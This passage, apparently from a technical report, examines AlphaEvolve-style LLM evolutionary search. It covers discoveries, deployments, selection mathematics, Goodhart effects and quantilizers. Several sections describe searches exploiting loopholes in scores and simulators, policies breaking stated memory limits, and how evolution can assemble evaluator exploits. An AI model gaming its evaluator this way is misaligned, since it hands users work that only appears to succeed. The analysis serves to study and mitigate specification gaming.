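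The search programs become specialized during a run. According to Novikov and colleagues, early programs are good at making large gains from a crude start, and later ones are good at refining a construction that is already nearly optimal. Each program runs until its time is up and passes on a construction. The final record often comes from a sequence of programs, and the last one might do poorly from scratch.

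*Generalizer mode* has a different purpose. Here the program has to produce a good construction for every size, and the evaluator averages its score over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used it for *Kakeya sets*. Take a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around, where p is a prime number. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction of size

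```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. With p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The two leading terms were known, so the gain is only in the smaller terms.

The program gives a set for each prime, but it doesn't prove the formula for the set's size. The team passed promising programs to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived formulas and proofs. They then compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a fully machine-checked proof. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

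The four-dimensional construction is also close to one in the literature. After simple changes of variable, the two are identical outside a three-dimensional part of the space. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the earlier construction, but the model may have seen it, or work based on it, in training. The result therefore doesn't show whether the system recalled the construction or rediscovered it.

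For several problems, programs generalized better and used more fundamental ideas when the researchers supplied the best earlier solutions only for small sizes. A plausible explanation is that a program given many examples can do well by treating each one separately.

### The value of a hint

A *Nikodym set* is a relative of the Kakeya set. Every point of the space has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps for the point itself. The goal is again to make the set as small as possible. The team looked at how many points can be left out in planes with q² points, where q is the square of a prime power.

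With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers knew from the literature that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, and they told AlphaEvolve this when they repeated the experiment. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that left out the full amount, up to smaller terms. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

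The hint didn't include a method for building such a set, and the evaluator and selection rule presumably stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the programs the model proposed. The model may have known the construction from its training and needed the number to retrieve it, or the number may have kept it from using the run for small refinements of a weaker idea. The exponent 3/2 may also have been a clue, since it suggests using the smaller number system with √q elements inside the larger one. The comparison seems to rest on one experiment of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain a jump to a different order of magnitude. If the hint did make the difference, the model was able to write much better programs than selection had produced without it.

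In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analyzing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which gave them a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the best in the literature. Tao wrote it up separately.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In their experience, it follows the gist of the advice in the prompt and makes as much use of it as it can. Designing the evaluator also takes expertise. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, because it rewards small improvements. The searches also found loopholes in carelessly designed scores, which the team calls a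 "cheating phenomenon". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Discovery reports usually show only the final constraints and rewards.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight, and they imagine labeling some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard". The four-dimensional Kakeya set fits their conclusion, as does FunSearch's eight-dimensional cap set, which Holden later derived from a classical one. The conclusion is hard to test, though, because almost any construction looks within reach once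 someone has explained it.

### Eleven dimensions

The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The spheres' positions are vectors with integer coordinates, so exact arithmetic can confirm that no spheres overlap.

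*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents later raised the record from 593 to 604. The agents submitted arrangements to a platform called EinsteinArena, where they looked at one another's intermediate results and built on them. Another multi-agent system, The Station, then produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres and theorems about their structure. EinsteinArena's shared collection of solutions resembles AlphaEvolve's program database, but no central loop has to select what each agent reads.

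In 12 dimensions the record was 840 spheres. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, used the same integer vectors and reached 840 easily but got no further. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports an arrangement of 841, found with a new way of choosing the starting arrangement. It also came close to 842. Two spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their directions is at most 0.5, but the largest inner product in the 842-sphere arrangement is 0.5009, so it doesn't count.

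Yang and colleagues used their own multi-agent system to improve the record in 19 higher dimensions. In dimension 25, the system moved a layer of 552 spheres without changing their relative positions, which made room for one more sphere and brought the total to 197,580. They argue that computer searches usually begin with a fixed description of the problem, such as a list of coordinates, and that progress often depends on changing that description. In AlphaEvolve, the user chooses the form of answer that the evaluator accepts, but an evolved program can describe the problem differently internally.

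### Dividing the credit

Anyone can check the 593 spheres pair by pair, just as anyone can check FunSearch's cap set. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which covers the use of AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, sets the general standard that a mathematical discovery made with AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. But checking the spheres doesn't show whether the vectors came from a very capable model, a long search or a lucky guess.

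The 48-multiplication method has at least four possible sources. People chose complex numbers, the rounding and the matrix sizes. The model wrote the noise and the penalties, which are common machine-learning techniques it would have seen many times in training. The loop kept a chain of 15 useful mutations. The step-by-step adjustment of weights, most of it ordinary numerical computing, found the 2,304 numbers. If any one of these had been missing, the run might have failed, or it might have reached 48 another way.

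Copies of AlphaEvolve suggest that, for some problems, neither Google's own loop nor its Gemini models are essential. On a problem about packing circles into a square, *GigaEvo* got a total radius of 2.636, practically the same as the 2.6358 that Novikov and colleagues report. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which can run on models with downloadable weights, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. However, the builders of these systems had the advantage of knowing which scores were possible, and the Nikodym experiment suggests that such knowledge can help a great deal. Measuring what the loop and the model each contribute would require removing one part at a time while keeping the task, evaluator and budget the same.

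## Evolved code in data centres, chips and model training

A program that runs in a data center has to handle jobs that didn't exist when the search ended, so its score during the search is only a forecast of how well it will perform, whereas a cap set or an arrangement of spheres only has to be checked once. Google has put several of AlphaEvolve's programs into use and measured the effect of one of them across all its data centers.

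### Placing jobs on machines

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its processor is idle, and engineers call the idle half *stranded*. Avoiding this is a bin packing problem like FunSearch's, except that every item has two sizes. Novikov and colleagues took the scoring rule Borg was using and evolved it into this one:

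```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
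| B | 20 | 20 GB | 0.2 | 0.8 | −5.25 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The job goes to machine C. Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 16 free cores but only 4 GB of free memory. The two ratios in the formula add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and their sum grows without limit as c and m move apart. Because c + m can never exceed 2, a lopsided fit can score worse than any balanced one, even one that fills the machine completely (−4). Among balanced fits, the rule prefers the emptiest machine, the opposite of best fit.

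During the search, the evaluator scored each rule in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The team then ran a *held-out test* on more recent workloads, which the search had never seen. The new rule beat the old one, so Google deployed it across its entire fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

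This is much better evidence than a simulator score alone. The Borg rule may be as specialized as FunSearch's rule for Weibull items, but it only has to work at Google. It had been running there for more than a year when Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. However, they don't explain how they estimated how many resources the old rule would have stranded, and an average doesn't show whether the gain shrank as workloads changed.

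The team preferred the formula to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose the machines. The formula performed better, and engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. It contains no language model and no search. The optimization was finished before the formula reached a data center, whereas the search programs that AlphaEvolve evolved for mathematics still optimize when they run.

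### Kernels and circuits

A *kernel* is a small program written for a particular kind of chip. One kernel Google uses to train Gemini multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Engineers could search for a good size whenever the shapes changed, which interrupts research, or spend months writing a general rule.

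Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule instead. Their evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, so this search didn't depend on a simulator. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half to the evaluator and kept the other half for testing. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

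Novikov and colleagues describe the Borg rule's decisions as "effectively correct by construction". Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the formula only ranks those. The tiling rule is similar, since every valid tiling produces the same matrix product, apart from rounding. Both rules choose among options that already work, so a bad choice wastes time or capacity but doesn't produce a wrong answer. This doesn't guarantee speed or efficiency, so both rules still needed held-out tests.

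The other two results needed a separate check for correctness. One was a change to an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's description in Verilog, the standard language for chip design, and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the tools that turn Verilog into a layout of logic gates also found the same improvement independently, so the chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

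The last result concerns *attention*, the operation that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level instructions that a compiler had generated for this operation. These edits could change the calculation itself, so the evaluator compared each proposal with the original code on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare cases, but human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15% faster, for one configuration of one model. Novikov and colleagues describe the method's potential but do not report that Google put the optimized code into service.

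### Larger claims

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. They reported that it had proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit for the next TPUs, but they gave no measurements for the circuit, and it isn't clear whether it is the one from 2025. They also reported that AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and had contributed to compiler strategies that shrink software by nearly 9%. By their account, it took two days to find better policies for managing a processor's cache, a job that used to take months.

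Two technical papers appear to be the basis for the compiler and cache claims, and both claims look more modest in them. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for a compiler, including one that decides when to replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. The compiler checks that the replacement is legal before it consults the rule, so the resulting program is always correct. Across more than ten of Google's programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average, about 0.3 percentage points more than the 8.52% achieved by a neural network Google was already using. The evolved rule is still attractive because it is 143 lines of readable code and the compiler no longer has to include a neural network.

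Unusually, Chen and colleagues also report searches that went badly. When they evolved the same kind of rule for speed instead of size, the search stalled at 2.4% slower than the compiler's standard rule. A newer Gemini model, starting from scratch, hadn't beaten the standard rule after about a week. It did so only when it started from the older model's best rule, and then by 0.61%. The starting rule seems to have mattered as much as the better model, although this is a single comparison. For another compiler decision, the search settled on a rule that always returns the same number and came within 0.15% of the hand-written rule's performance.

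Some of the optimization in these experiments took place outside both the model and the evolutionary loop. The model wrote a rule with adjustable numbers, and ordinary tuning software tried different values for them. This sped up the search and reduced the share of invalid candidates from more than 65% to 13%.

When a processor's cache is full, a replacement policy decides which data to discard. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a policy that, in a simulator, improved processor speed by 5.3% over the best earlier policy on recordings of Google workloads. The search took two days, but it usually started from the source code of that earlier policy, so it built on years of human work. On an older set of benchmarks that researchers have studied heavily, 18 days of searching improved speed by 0.9%.

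Gupta and colleagues had trouble keeping the policies realistic. The prompt set a strict limit on each policy's memory use, but the models occasionally generated policies that exceeded it, so people checked the final candidates by hand. To save time, the evaluator also ran shorter simulations than the official competition does, and some gains disappeared in the longer simulations. The search also found a loophole in the simulator, one of several known exploits of this kind.

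### Customers

Google Cloud announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and general availability on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). Customers have to supply code that already works, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, which also advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where exact methods exist and will probably do better.

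Customers report large gains. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, shortened its picking routes by 10.4%, and the retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5%. Coolblue's evaluator combined short-term and long-term accuracy and strictly penalized underestimating demand, since running out of stock is costly.

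These figures are weak evidence of what a typical customer can expect. As InfoQ points out, they all come from Google or from testimonials on its blog, and there are no independent benchmarks. Companies whose searches failed have little reason to write a testimonial. Some accounts also leave out details. Novikov and colleagues report accuracy gains of 10% at the advertising company WPP, but WPP's own statement, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, gives 5–10% depending on the use. The May 2026 account also describes an electricity-grid model that improved from finding workable solutions in 14% of cases to over 88%. A summary by Kohli, a chief scientist at Google, adds that the potential to stabilize grids was shown "in simulations".

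### Systems research in simulators

Academic researchers usually can't test their ideas on a fleet of data centers. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, compares several studies of evolved scheduling rules and finds that only the AlphaEvolve study reports production use. The other studies score their candidates in simulators or test programs.

In the best-known of these studies, *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 11 problems in networking, databases and other computer systems, mostly in simulators. A search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting a few hours to a few days of human preparation. Most of the evolved programs matched or beat the best human solution or a strong baseline, but one, for compressing neural networks, was clearly worse.

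One problem is finishing a job by a deadline on *spot instances*, spare cloud machines that are 60–90% cheaper but which the provider can take back at any time. The best published rule spreads the work evenly over the available time. Under it, a job that falls behind takes any spot instance on offer and may lose the machine before setup is finished. Under the evolved rule, the job waits if the supply has recently been unstable and there is time to spare. In the simulator, this increased savings by 7% on average while meeting every deadline.

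Another problem is spreading the parts of a large language model evenly over many chips. OpenEvolve found a method that does this in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for unpublished code from a leading AI lab. Both use the same zigzag trick, but the lab's code was probably not in the model's training data because it was not public. In a third problem, ordering database transactions, OpenEvolve started with a random order and arrived at the best published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues think this algorithm probably was in the training data.

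In *Let the Barbarians In*, a longer follow-up, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source systems on ten problems and repeated every experiment three times. They limited each run to 100 rounds, whereas OpenEvolve had found its spot instance rule in round 389 of 400. With the smaller budget, OpenEvolve's rules were on average more expensive than the published one, costing 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3, against 101.7. GEPA, another of the three systems, beat the published rule, with 99.1 using GPT-5 and 95.7 using Gemini 3. None of the systems improved on the human solution for moving data cheaply between cloud providers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of how often the method works, and the budget can decide the outcome.

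### Feedback into Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster matrix multiplication kernel it found sped up the training of the same model family. Novikov and colleagues call this a novel instance of Gemini optimizing its own training. The feedback loop is real, but the measured effect is small and would shorten a 100-day training run by one day.

The two percentages also imply that this kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. The saving made later training slightly cheaper but didn't make Gemini better at writing programs. For the loop to improve its own proposer, Google would have to spend the money saved on a better model. Even if ten successive rounds each saved another 1%, training time would fall by less than 10%, and every round would involve deploying new code and training a new model.

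Google was still quoting the 1% saving in Gemini's training in December 2025, and the May 2026 account gives no newer figure. Klarna's result suggests that larger savings are possible in principle, but Gemini's training code had probably already received much more expert attention than Klarna's.

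## The mathematics of selecting by score

The reported discoveries don't settle whether the language model has to optimize anything for a search to succeed, but elementary probability shows that it doesn't. A model could keep writing the same mixture of good and bad programs, with no aim, and the whole system could still optimize hard because the outer loop discards most of what the model writes.

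### The best of n

Start with independent sampling, where the loop gives no feedback. Suppose the scores of the model's programs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Real scores are messier, since many programs crash, but this is a useful baseline. The best of n programs then scores above the average by an amount that depends only on n and on the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

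| Programs drawn | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

For large n, the expected best score grows very slowly, like √(2 ln n). Raising it from 3.2 to 4.9 takes a thousand times as many programs.

Selection of this kind only changes the probabilities of programs that the model could already write. It can make a program at most n times more likely, because a program must appear in at least one of the n draws to win. A common measure of the overall shift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Selection multiplies each program's probability by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the programs that selection picks. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

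For the best of n, the calculation is short. Rank everything the model might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A program at rank u wins if one draw produces it and the other n − 1 draws fall below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor is

```
ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. With n = 8,000 this comes to about 8.0 nats.

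Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, choosing the better one can shift its output by at most ln 2, about 0.7 nats, regardless of the number of draws. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same thing twice, which is probably the case for most programs longer than a few lines.

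*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if scores are normal with standard deviation σ, no selection method that diverges from the model's distribution by K nats can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). At eight nats the limit is 4.0 standard deviations, and taking the best of 8,000 independent samples, which diverges by about that much, already gains 3.8 on average. Independent sampling is therefore close to the most efficient way to use a small divergence, and a search that gains much more has to move further from what the model writes unprompted.

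### Keeping each success

Evolutionary search does this by building on its own results. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to reach the program that found the 48-multiplication method. As a simplified model of such a run, suppose that a program needs 15 particular changes and that the language model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. An attempt to make all of them at once succeeds with probability (1/100)¹⁵, or 10⁻³⁰, and a million such attempts raise the chance of success only to about 10⁻²⁴. If the loop keeps each successful change and the changes must come in a fixed order, each takes about 100 attempts on average and the whole program about 1,500. If the changes can come in any order, about 330 are enough on average.

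This process is 10³⁰ times as likely to produce the finished program as one blind attempt is, which corresponds to 69 nats. Independent sampling with 1,500 draws can't exceed 6.3 nats. The best-of-n formula therefore doesn't limit an evolutionary loop, where the model is frozen but starts from a better program after every success.

This assumes that each change raises the score by itself. If two of the changes help only in combination, the model has to make both at once, which takes 10,000 attempts on average and raises the total to about 11,300. If all five help only in combination, the search needs ten billion attempts on average. This is why scores that reward partial progress matter, as in AlphaEvolve's cylinder problem. FunSearch's islands and changing temperature can also help, because a lower-scoring program may survive long enough for the model to make the second change.

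The same arithmetic shows how the loop's contribution depends on the model:

| Chance of each change | One attempt at all 15 succeeds | Average attempts if the loop keeps each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 time in 10³⁰ | 1,500 |
| 10% | 1 time in 10¹⁵ | 150 |
| 50% | 1 time in 33,000 | 30 |
| 90% | 1 time in 5 | 17 |

When the proposer is weak, nearly all of the optimization comes from selection, so a loop can optimize without any help from the proposer. If the proposer is very good, asking it for the finished program a few times would be almost as easy as running the loop. Controlled experiments that compare evolution with independent sampling are a better guide than arithmetic to whether AlphaEvolve's loop optimizes without the proposer's help.

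### Four ways for a score to fail

Selection raises the score, but the user wants whatever the score is supposed to measure. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

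In *regressional* Goodhart, the score equals the true goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a favorable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In code search, the program with the shortest measured time is probably fast, but timing noise probably also made it look faster than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

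In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship holds in ordinary cases but breaks down in extreme ones. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Likewise, a data center simulator might be accurate for the job patterns engineers have seen but badly wrong for the strange ones an unusual scheduling rule creates.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the score, or on something correlated with it, and the action doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can change a student's grade without teaching the student anything. A user of AlphaEvolve might notice that good programs tend to have more comments and ask the model for more comments. The model would probably add them without writing better code.

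*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal, who knows the measure and exploits it. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These distinctions help identify where dangerous optimization could occur. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, so they would appear even if the proposer made random changes, as in Koza's genetic programming. Adversarial effects require a proposer with its own aim beyond the task. A program that scores well but works badly is not, by itself, evidence of such an aim.

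### How much of the gain is real?

The size of the regressional effect depends on the kind of error. Take the case where the true value and the error are independent and both normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the best of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of this to believe. With everything measured from its average,

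```
expected true value = score · Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))
```

Here the fraction is one half. The winner is about 2.3 better than average, and the other 2.3 of its measured advantage is luck. A perfect evaluator would have found a program 3.2 better than average. Selection is still worthwhile because a program's expected true value rises with its score. Testing the winner again with independent errors would give an unbiased estimate of the gain.

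The result is different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a program scores 10. If true values and errors are both normal, with likelihoods that fall like e^(−x²/2), a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10. Now suppose the true values stay normal but the likelihood of an error of size x falls like 1/x³. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 then has a relative likelihood of 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 34 million for an even split, so almost every program that scores 10 has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

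Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of the programs that qualify falls back to the average of unselected programs as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result is even worse when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, because among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value.

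Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, neural networks that predict which answers people will prefer, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring for chatbots, but evaluators of code can fail more abruptly. If the score is a speedup and a program makes the timer report almost no time, the error in the score has almost no limit.

### A rare exploit in a long run

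An *evaluator exploit* is a program that scores well through a gap in the evaluator, without doing the task. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit. The chance that at least one appears among n proposals is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. In the table below, true values are normally distributed, the evaluator is otherwise perfect, and an exploit outscores every program that isn't an exploit but is only average at the real task.

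| Proposals | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected true gain of the winner | The same without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 55% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The last row is the longest run that Google's service allows. At the assumed exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no exploit in a million proposals, about what FunSearch needed, is less than 1 in 10⁴³. To keep the risk below 1%, the rate would have to be lower than 1 in 100 million. FunSearch's cap set skeleton comes close to this ideal because the evolved function can only reorder vectors. For other evaluators, a short trial gives little assurance, since an inspection of 1,000 proposals would find no exploit about 90% of the time at the assumed rate.

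These figures assume independent draws. Evolution is likely to make exploits more common, because an exploit with a top score becomes a parent and many of its descendants inherit it. Cumulative selection can also assemble an exploit piece by piece. If an exploit needs three changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance, independent sampling takes a million attempts on average. If each change inflates the score a little further, evolution takes about 300. The exploit rate also depends on the model and the prompt. Searches with language models have produced a number of exploits in practice.

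### Measured curves

The expected gain in the table rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured a curve of this shape in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices, picked the best of n answers according to a small model, and checked them with the gold model. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

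```
R = d · (α − β·d)
```

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterward. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so one could optimize against them harder before the gold score declined.

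Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline by themselves, because they shrink the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They expected no adversarial effects because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights step by step. It required far more divergence than choosing the best of n to reach a similar result, and it followed a different formula, d·(α − β ln d). They concluded that divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, which presumably applies to evolutionary loops as well.

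Later work has mostly confirmed the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and chose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly like the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the highest score by only about 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, since ln M without the square root fitted almost as well.

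The numbers from these studies don't apply to AlphaEvolve, because most of its evaluators are ordinary code and some, such as the check that a set is a cap set, make no errors. But an evaluator with a limited set of tests also contains limited information about what the user wants, and searching longer doesn't add any.

### Capping the pressure

If too much selection is harmful, one remedy is to select less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a formal version called the *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted *base distribution*, such as the things a person might plausibly do. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

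A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause, or 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for any harm the score overlooks, even if nobody knows what that harm is. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same bound has a higher expected score.

In code search, the natural base distribution is the model's own output. A user could draw 8,000 programs independently and pick one at random from the best 80 instead of taking the top scorer. With the exploit rate assumed above, this lowers the chance of getting an exploit from 55% to about 1%, but it also lowers the expected score from 3.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above average. Taking the best of 100 programs would require much less compute and be nearly as good, with the same 1% risk and an expected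 score of 2.5.

The cap is a multiple of the base distribution's harm, so it offers little protection if that harm is large, for example because the model often writes exploits unprompted or does so deliberately. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, adds that the guarantee on overall performance requires a limit on how far the score can understate the true value. Without that limit, imitating the base distribution is safer. Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximize those points fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01.

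Repetition is the harder problem for evolutionary search. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an evolutionary loop selects repeatedly from programs that earlier selection has shaped. If each round can raise a program's probability by at most a factor of 100, 15 rounds can raise it by 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, so the cap gives no protection. If the cap of 100 applies to the whole run instead, the program with 15 improbable changes has at most a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of being produced. The cap depends only on a program's probability under the base distribution, so it excludes a useful discovery as strictly as an equally improbable exploit.

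## Controlled experiments on what the loop and the model contribute

Most reports of discoveries contain no experiment that changes one part of the system and keeps the rest the same, but several teams published such experiments in 2026.

### One sample, many samples and feedback

Comparing evolution with a single answer from the model mixes up the effects of selection and feedback. Sampling many programs and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest already uses selection, so the gain over a single sample measures the value of selection. Evolution also puts good programs back into the prompt. Its lead over the best of many samples, with the same budget, measures only the value of this feedback.

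Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, measured all of these quantities on one task, writing an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. Smith, an independent researcher, had built an agent that follows the steps of the scientific method and wanted to know which steps helped. Each search made 15 scored attempts, and Smith ran ten searches of each kind:

| Method | Average score |
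|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.780 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| 15 attempts with feedback, same prompt | 0.846 |
| 15 attempts with feedback, minimal prompt | 0.890 |
| 15 attempts with the full scientific method | 0.794 |

With the same prompt, selection raised the score by 0.065 and feedback added almost nothing. A minimal prompt containing only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and the last attempt did better. Smith made no independent attempts with that prompt, so part of the gain may come from the prompt itself. The full method, which required the agent to write hypotheses, predictions and post-mortems, did worse than independent attempts and used about seven times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write.

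Seven of the ten versions of the loop failed to beat the best of 15 independent attempts. This negative result is more credible because Smith registered the analysis in advance and expected the full method to win, but it covers only one task and one model. Each independent attempt was also an agent session of about a million tokens, far more work than the single model call that produces an AlphaEvolve proposal.

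A system can still be optimizing when evolution only ties with independent sampling. In Smith's experiment, using the evaluator to choose among 15 attempts gave a much better result than the 0.780 that a user without an evaluator would have gotten on average.

### Removing parts and swapping models

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran each version three times on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The version without evolution gave the model the same starting program every time. Another version left background information out of the prompt, and another used only a small language model. Each change made the results significantly worse.

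The loop and the model therefore both matter in AlphaEvolve, but it's hard to tell from these results how much each contributes. Their contributions depend on each other, since feedback can only build on good proposals, and a strong model can't use background information that the prompt leaves out. The version without evolution still kept the best program it found, so its worse results measure the value of feedback, not selection. It also had to reach a good program in a single edit, whereas the program behind the 48-multiplication method came after 15 mutations.

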